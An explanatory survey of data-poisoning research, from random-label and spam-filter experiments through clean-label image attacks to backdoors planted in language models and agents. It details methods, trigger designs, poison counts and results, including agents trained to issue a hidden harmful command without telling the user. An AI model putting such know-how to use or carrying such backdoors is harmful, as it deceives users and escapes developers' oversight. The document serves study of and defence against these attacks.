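Experimenters test how close real models come to the worst case by corrupting a known part of a public dataset, training a model on it and counting the model's errors. Most of the experiments on classifiers took place between 2008 and 2021, with models that are small by the standards of 2026. Their percentages are therefore not estimates of present risk, but the experiments show how corrupted examples change a model.

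### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes, keeping the images, network and training settings the same. A network with 1.65 million weights reproduced all 50,000 random labels. They had expected training to stall or slow down a lot, because nothing in a picture now predicted its label. The network was right on 9.78% of test images, about what guessing would give, compared with 85.75% when it trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

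The networks could do this because they had more weights than they needed. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

When only some of the labels were randomised, the network still fitted every label, right or wrong, and its test error rose steadily with the share randomised. It had learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest. Researchers still debate why a model that can memorise anything learns real patterns at all. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the random-label result to mean that the set of functions such networks can learn is not simple, even in effect, though the networks do well on natural data.

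The result means that a defender cannot treat low training error as evidence of clean labels. It also means that the network can probably fit an attacker's example, however odd it is.

### Learning when most labels are wrong

A year later, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reported results that seemed to suggest the opposite. The researchers kept a correct label for every training image and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. With ten, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, another reached 70% on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's first five guesses.

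The digit classifier can learn from a hundred random labels for every clean one because the correct label is still the most common. Spread over ten digits, the random labels give each digit about ten, and the clean label brings the correct digit to about 11. Within each training batch, the random labels push the weights in conflicting directions and mostly cancel, while the correct labels push the same way. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more resistant to noise, as expected if the random labels cancel.

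Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all 50,000 correct labels in CIFAR-10 and added half a million random ones. That is ten random labels for each correct one, so 91% of the labels were random. Replacing 91% of the labels would have left only about 4,500 images with their original labels. The number of correct labels mattered a great deal. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues' network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

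The two studies also assigned random labels differently. Zhang and colleagues gave each image one fixed label, which the network could memorise over many passes. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with conflicting labels, which no function can fit. This might have made their task easier, so they repeated part of the work on MNIST digits with a separate image for every random label, and the results were essentially the same. With the 2,500 correct labels they used, MNIST has only enough images to test this up to about 23 random labels per correct one.

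Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes. The networks stayed accurate until one wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, which is the situation an attacker tries to create. The researchers explicitly assumed that nobody was choosing the errors.

### Poisoning a spam filter by sending it mail

In the 2008 attack by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Once the recipient marks them as spam, the filter begins to count ordinary words against a message, as in the experiment by Stern and colleagues.

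The formula for word scores, s / (s + h), helps to explain why 1% of the training messages was enough. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "trombone" occurs in ten of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its spam score is zero. An attacker then sends 100 messages that each contain a long list of words, including "trombone". The word now occurs in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 91%. Many words in a typical message are about this rare, so a few attack messages can raise the spam scores of a large part of someone's vocabulary.

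This is availability poisoning, so the loss of accuracy on legitimate mail is itself the success of the attack.

### Calculating the most harmful example

The spam attack relies on volume. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) instead looked for the single most damaging training example. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them, while tolerating some examples on the wrong side. Only examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side determine the boundary's position.

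The attacker adds one point with a fixed label c and chooses its position x. This creates two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training: for each position x, the owner's procedure fits a model f_x to the honest data D plus the attack point. The outer problem is the attacker's, who wants the x that makes f_x as bad as possible on a separate set V of honest examples:

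maximise over x: Σ over (v, y) in V of max(0, 1 − y·f_x(v))

where f_x = the model trained on D plus (x, c)

The labels y are +1 or −1, and a term is zero only when the model classifies that example correctly by a sufficient margin. The position x affects the sum only through training, so testing each position directly would require a full retraining. Biggio and colleagues avoid most of this retraining by using a formula for how far the trained boundary shifts when the attack point moves slightly. The boundary shifts smoothly as long as the same examples keep determining it. The attacker copies an honest example and flips its label, then repeatedly moves the copy a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and updates the model, stopping when the gain is negligible. The procedure finds a good position, though not necessarily the best.

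The experiments used pairs of digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the published runs, a single attack image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an image whose label had already been flipped, so the increase came from altering the image itself. In one case, a 7 labeled "1" became a blurry 7 with a straighter lower stroke.

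This attacker knows the learning method and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues called knowing all the training data generally unrealistic, and suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead. A hundred images is also a very small training set. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes more plausible targets: classifiers that their owners keep retraining on data collected in use, especially with little or no human labelling.

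### Backdoors in digits and traffic signs

In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole training process. The attacker copies some training images, adds a trigger to each copy, changes its label, and trains the classifier on the original images and the altered copies together.

The researchers started with images of digits, using either one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They used the single pixel to test all 90 ways of making the classifier mislabel one digit as another. The attack success rate was at least 99.91% each time, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They reported that poisoning 10% of the training images was enough.

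In the traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a detector on 8,612 photographs of American roads to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Their description of this attack gives no poison rate. The backdoored detectors misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph of one sign, but it shows that the trigger doesn't have to be a digital edit.

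Clean accuracy fell by less than 1% with the yellow square and the flower. With the bomb, it fell from 90.0% to 87.1% on average, and from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed-limit signs. A buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

In the last experiment by Gu and colleagues, a user downloaded the backdoored American sign detector and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than one built from a detector without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. Gu and colleagues found groups of units that responded only to the trigger, which had survived because the user retrained only the layers after them. A backdoor can therefore survive retraining on clean data, but in this case it only made the model less accurate and no longer produced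 one chosen answer.

### Poisoned images with honest labels

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for poisoned images that would get past a careful annotator, who would catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Their attacker knows the model and its weights, but can't change labels or alter the image they want the model to get wrong. That knowledge is plausible when the victim starts from a widely used pretrained network.

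Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They start from an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and compute a poisoned image p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers, called features, that the network's second-to-last layer computes for image x. The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the fish. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog, and β sets the weight of this term. The computation alternates between a step towards the fish's features and a step back towards the dog's pixels. The result looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog", but its features are almost those of the fish. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to move to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and this puts the fish on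 that side too.

In their first test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large network to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They added one poisoned image, a poison rate of 0.06%, and repeated the experiment for 1,099 different target images. The attack succeeded every time, while accuracy on the other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points. They explained that the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any labels and the poisoned image was certain to have its intended effect.

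Retraining every layer made the attack much harder. A single poisoned image failed because the earlier layers adjusted to tell it apart from the target. To prevent this, the attacker blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into many different base images. With 50 of these images in CIFAR-10 (a poison rate of 0.1%), the model misclassified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The network was small, with a clean test accuracy of only 74.5%, and started from weights already trained on the same dataset.

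The attack also depends on how closely the attacker's network matches the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model, but describes differences between networks as an obstacle. Two networks can represent the same picture with quite different numbers, so one may place a poisoned dog picture near the fish while the other places it among ordinary dogs.

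### Image-text models without annotators

Some image classifiers are trained without annotators. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. The captions, written by whoever posted the images, provide the supervision. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the image and dissimilar when it doesn't. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

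In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models trained to match images with captions. They added the target image to the training data several times, each time with a different caption that fitted the same wrong class. Training can reduce the mismatch by changing how the model represents either the image or the captions. Changing the representation of one image is easier than changing those of many different captions, so training moves the image's representation towards those of the captions.

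Carlini and Terzis trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of three million images and captions from the web. With three poisoned pairs, or one in a million, the model had a 40% chance of putting the target image in the chosen class out of 1,000. With 15 poisoned pairs in a collection of 15 million, the chance was 20%. They wrote that the larger set was not much harder to poison, but this seems to understate the difference, since five times as many poisoned pairs worked half as often. For a backdoor, they put a small checkerboard patch on 300 images, or 0.01% of the three million, and the patch then worked on about half the images they tested. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images.

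In the targeted attack, the attacker trains the model on the same picture it will later misclassify. The model only has to memorise that picture, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown that networks are good at memorising. The attack is a threat when someone will submit the picture unchanged, as with a logo or a well-known photograph. The experiment didn't test whether the attack also works on a new photograph of the same object.

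These datasets were also far smaller than CLIP's. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a later study of defences, used the same three million pairs, citing limits on storage and computing power. Most of its attacks used 1,500 poisoned images. Neither study shows whether an attack on 400 million pairs would need three poisoned images, 400, or more.

### When the set-up changes

By 2020 many published attacks had success rates near 100%, but each team had tested its own method under its own conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four clean-label attacks as faithfully as they could and ran each 100 times with random images and classes. The attacks mostly worked as reported, and the researchers then changed one detail at a time.

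The success rate of feature collision, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a common training procedure and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as most developers do. It fell to 7% when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. Some attacks had only been tested on old or unusual networks, and the success rate of one fell from 69% to as low as 18% on a more typical network. Some of the supposedly "clean" images were visibly altered, including a poisoned image of a cat that was unrecognisable and that an annotator would presumably have thrown out.

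They then built a common test. Attackers could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and could poison 1% of the data, which meant 25 images out of 2,500 when the victim retrained the last layer of an existing network, and 500 out of 50,000 when the victim trained from scratch. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | Original set-up, rebuilt | Last layer only, attacker knows the network | Last layer only, attacker doesn't know it | Training from scratch |
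|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | Not rebuilt | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | Not rebuilt | Not tested | Not tested | 26 |

Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, and bullseye polytope is a later version. Witches' Brew uses images that change the weights during training in much the way a mislabelled target would. The two backdoor attacks leave the training images correctly labelled and without a conspicuous trigger.

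Most values in the last column are close to zero. Even an unpoisoned network that is right 95% of the time would put an image in one particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. But Witches' Brew succeeded in a quarter of the trials, and in 32% of those on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where the attacker had only 250 images. Bullseye polytope succeeded every time on TinyImageNet when the attacker knew the network and the victim retrained only its last layer.

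Schwarzschild and colleagues also held the poison rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. Success rates changed considerably, and not in a consistent direction, so it makes little sense to rank attacks from different papers by poison rate. These results are a strong reason to distrust the headline figures for clean-label attacks, but they don't apply to the attacks on image-text models or to the simpler backdoors of Gu and colleagues, in which the attacker also changes the labels.

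### Random flips and backdoors side by side

In a small study, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared the simpler backdoors with random label flips on the same data and at the same poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They used 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and three older kinds of model: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees).

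Random label flips noticeably reduced the accuracy of the two linear models. Logistic regression's accuracy on the digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0% when 20% of the labels were wrong. The random forest lost at most 0.75 points, barely more than the sampling error of a test with 2,000 images. The backdoor, a white square of nine pixels in a corner, had an attack success rate of 96.7% to 100% across all models, datasets and poison rates. It reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.2 points for the digits and 3.3 for the clothing.

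A backdoor evidently doesn't need a deep network. In the digit images that corner is normally black, so a linear model only has to put a large weight on nine otherwise useless pixels. The random forest had the best clean accuracy and withstood random label flips best, yet it learned the backdoor almost perfectly. A model's resistance to accidental label errors is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker.

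The study doesn't establish how few poisoned images would have been enough, because the backdoor was already close to its maximum effect at the lowest rate tested, 5%, or 400 images. Khan and Abusaqer describe their work as a compact baseline and acknowledge that it uses a visible trigger and no deep networks.

### Getting the poison into the data

A single well-run experiment can establish that a mechanism works. The dog and fish test showed that correct labels don't make a training set safe. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because someone may find a better attack. Feature collision had a 22% success rate in the common test, while bullseye polytope, published two years later, reached 85%.

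In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave images on the web for a crawler to collect, but didn't test this. The 40% chance of success that Carlini and Terzis report applies only once three poisoned pairs are in the dataset. If only one in a hundred posted images ended up in the dataset, an attacker would have to post about 300 to expect three, all before the compilers collected the data.

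Some attackers can get data into a training set more easily than others. A company that trains a model for a customer, as in the traffic-sign experiment, already has the data. A spammer only has to send mail to a filter that learns from it. For someone who posts pictures in the hope that they will be used for training, the probability of success is the laboratory success rate multiplied by the probability that the pictures reach the training set. No experiment on a classifier measured the latter.

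## Laboratory experiments on language models

Because pretraining a language model is so expensive, researchers at first studied poisoning only in the later, cheaper stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the pretraining data and measured the effect on the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker wrote 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, but could not choose where the poisoned documents fell in the training order and had no access to the later stages.

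After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model on clean example answers and then on clean preference data. The second step used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons between answers, without a separate model to score them. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. This threshold is low, but it is the right one for testing whether ordinary later training removes what an attacker has planted.

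### Four attacks at one poison rate

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors. When the prompt contained a trigger, the chatbot was supposed to produce gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word (which could expose a company's confidential instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and was meant to make the chatbot favour one product over another or state a false fact to anyone who asked.

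The attacker wrote the poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers mark each turn with special formatting, which an outsider can't know in advance, so the attacker used the formats of five other chatbots.

The gibberish attack worked best, making poisoned models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were indistinguishable from those of clean models. In the second attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The attack without a trigger shifted the models' answers about products and facts, even when the questions were worded differently from those in the poisoned documents. One false answer from the 7-billion-parameter model was that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

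The attack on the models' safety training did not measurably persist. The trigger still changed the output, but the result was often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated pattern.

They then repeated the gibberish attack at lower poison rates and found that it persisted down to 0.001%, or one million tokens. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%.

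All these models trained on the same amount of text, so a given share of poisoned text always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number. If it depends on the share, an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a trillion-token training set must write a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each. If it depends on the number, the attacker has no more to write for a large model than for a small one.

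### 72 models and 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the training data. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text.

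There were eight combinations of model and dataset. For each, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated the training three times with different random settings, which gave 72 models. The backdoor was again designed to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred random tokens. Anthropic says the researchers chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas most other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning.

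To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for fluent text, whose tokens are mostly fairly predictable, and high for random tokens, which are nearly unpredictable. If every token in a text had a probability of 2%, its perplexity would be 50. They counted an increase of more than 50 when the trigger was present as a success, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

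The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. To poison 0.1% of the largest model's training text, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

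Anthropic's published charts suggest that 100 documents were too few because training ended before the model had processed enough of them. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after processing about 110 of them. The two larger models began to do so after around 140 to 150, and the smallest after about 190.

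"Near-constant" fits this threshold better than it fits the strength of the effect. With 250 documents, the smallest model finished with an increase of about 240, and the others with roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460. Once a model produces nonsense, more poison doesn't seem to make its output much worse.

### Why more clean text did not dilute the poison

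The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but it was also about 22 times larger. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that clean text dilutes the poison and that larger models offset this because they learn more from each example. Experiments on their smaller models partly test this explanation. When the amount of clean text varied fourfold at a fixed model size, the gibberish still began after about the same number of poisoned documents.

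A simple explanation is that training on clean text without the trigger, like training on pictures without an odd mark, does not directly weaken the planted association. It could erase the association only as a side effect of changing the weights for other reasons.

This would make a backdoor quite different from general damage to a model's quality. Halder and colleagues found that general damage grows as a power of the poisoned share, and in that case clean text does counteract the poison. Planted opinions probably fall somewhere between the two. Genuine web pages also compare popular printer brands, and each one counteracts the attacker's pages, so an attacker might need more pages when there are more genuine ones on the subject. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues tested this.

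### Poisoned examples and training steps

Souly and colleagues ran a further experiment on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned passages that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned passages the model had been trained on.

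The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned passages to learn the backdoor when the researchers packed them more densely into each batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential training steps on poisoned data. A batch of 1,024 passages produces a single update to the weights. If a tenth of every batch is poisoned, 1,000 poisoned passages are spread over about ten updates, but if half of it is poisoned, they are spread over only about two. The passages in a batch are all applied to the same version of the model, so many of the poisoned ones contribute a correction that the others already provide.

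Souly and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. In another test with Pythia, only four updates were enough to create a strong backdoor when their batches were made up entirely of poison, about 4,100 passages in total. The amount of clean text the model had seen beforehand, which ranged from 35,000 to 142,000 batches, made no difference.

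The exception hardly matters for a real attack on pretraining. At Pythia's batch size, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would fill about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among these at random, nearly every one lands in a batch with no other poisoned document and so contributes to a separate update. Under this hypothesis, that is the most efficient arrangement for the attacker.

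### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely while keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This is better evidence than the pretraining runs that clean data does not dilute the poison, because the model size did not change.

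They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

To these runs they fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^p)

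where n is the size of the training set and p the number of poisoned examples. As p grows, 0.9^p approaches zero, and any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to one. The size of the dataset matters very little. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 that the attack needed in practice, so the shape of the formula is more informative than its values. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

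The learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With a training set of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The required number is therefore nearly constant only for a given training procedure, and an outside attacker doesn't know the developer's procedure.

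### What later training removes

A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean data. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues kept training for at least 1,700 more batches after the last poisoned one, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the fall depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they compared only three mixtures and chose not to draw a rule from them. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

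Clean training can also help the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that, just after poisoning, phrases that looked similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. This stopped soon after clean training resumed, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. A tester trying suspicious phrases would then be less likely to find the backdoor.

They also trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that chatbots receive. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The German questions trained the model against almost exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, which probably explains why they weakened the backdoor while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived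 fine-tuning. Ordinary helpful answers contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the model not to produce gibberish after one. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can train against behaviours that safety training already covers, but not against an arbitrary one.

Ordinary tests of ability don't show whether a model needs such training. On seven standard tests, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

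### Agents and hidden actions

Gibberish and German responses are easy to plant and measure, but few attackers would want them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes attacks through the data supply more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach one of the largest and most capable models a complex routine for stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested more harmful behaviours, but neither used a large model.

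Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and planted a backdoor in it. Once the system date reached a certain year, the backdoor made the model issue one harmful command alongside the correct one, without telling the user. They assumed an attacker who publishes the finished model and so controls all of its fine-tuning, but their experiment also tests whether the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

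Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, though 750 could be nearly half of the training set, and success became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they sorted the runs by the share of examples that were poisoned. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on identical data ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

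Clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden, so an attacker who swamps a small dataset with poisoned examples is likely to expose it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful models issued the harmful command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

This supports the earlier finding, but over a fourfold range of clean data, much smaller than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiments. The number of poisoned examples needed also differs greatly between attacks. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo took 50 to 90 examples, and the hidden command took at least ten times as many. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the difference may not be due to the behaviour.

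Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful command during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents in three further stages of training on clean data. The last stage rewarded the model for completing tasks that a program could check. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all three stages. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 10.5% for a rare trigger that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

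Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds is reasonable for software that runs constantly, but it makes the success rates much higher than they would be for a single attempt. An average chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%, and about 0.35% the 10.5%.

Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations like those of Zhang and colleagues. With the natural trigger, the sample conversations led to the harmful command on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a written rule as knowledge, which later training leaves intact, but learns the sample conversations as a habit, which new conversations overwrite. If so, a developer who filters out text that resembles chatbot transcripts would remove the weaker kind of poison.

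Hu and colleagues also tested the rare trigger with much less poisoned data. At a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, but the effect was far weaker. However, this agent had been through three more stages of training, and the behaviour was harder to learn. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single run and was higher than the result at 0.01%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. They never varied the amount of clean text, so their experiments don't test whether the required number of poisoned documents is constant.

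### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on three models of up to 4 billion parameters and found it much more effective on the larger ones. With the natural trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a large extrapolation from three small models.

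Other results on model size are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences without a trigger and found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. Perhaps larger models are better both at keeping a rare association that fine-tuning doesn't address and at learning from fine-tuning where it does apply. That would fit both findings, but nobody has tested it directly.

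Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check at the end which had survived. This would show how many documents an attack on a model of that size needs, at little extra cost because the developers are training the model anyway.

### Poison on a single subject

Much smaller amounts of poison can be enough in fine-tuning, where the dataset is small. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues attacked the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Developers often assemble the data for this stage from many tasks submitted by volunteers or paid workers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that the attack used about 100 poisoned examples, spread over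 several tasks, and made the model fail consistently on inputs that contained a politician's name. The examples looked harmless to human inspectors. According to Souly and colleagues, the same number made the model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative.

A name is a more useful trigger than a string of odd characters because people other than the attacker will type it. With a name as the trigger, the attacker poisons the training data once and never needs access to the finished product.

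Abbas and colleagues used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as the trigger. They fine-tuned models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on clean instructions mixed with a few prompts in that dialect paired with toxic answers. With about 4,000 clean examples and roughly 40 poisoned ones (1%), the smaller model's answers to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model. They measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and used another language model to judge the answers for stereotypes, so the size of the measured effect depends partly on how well those programs handle dialect.

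An attacker can make a model spread false information about a medicine without using a trigger. Abbas and colleagues give the example of an attacker who edits web articles to claim that a compound cures cancer, so that a medical model trained on them repeats the claim to patients. In the closest experiment described above, Zhang and colleagues planted false facts by always promoting the wrong answer to 50 comparisons with a known answer. The models still leaned towards the wrong answers after fine-tuning.

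Standard examinations for medical models can miss this, as accuracy tests can miss other targeted poisoning, because few if any of their questions concern the compound. Multiple-choice questions may also never elicit the free-text advice in which the false claim would appear. Unlike a backdoor, though, a planted falsehood is visible to anyone who asks about the right compound. A hospital that uses a model for a narrow purpose could therefore check for such falsehoods by writing its own questions about the medicines it prescribes.

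### Annotators who choose the wrong answer

An annotator who compares two answers has fewer ways to corrupt training data than someone who writes a web page, because the annotator writes no text and can only misreport which answer is better. False preferences can still be enough to plant a backdoor. In RankPoison, a 2024 attack described by Abbas and colleagues, a dishonest annotator marks selected answers as better when they are not. The resulting model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word, and behaved normally on other prompts.

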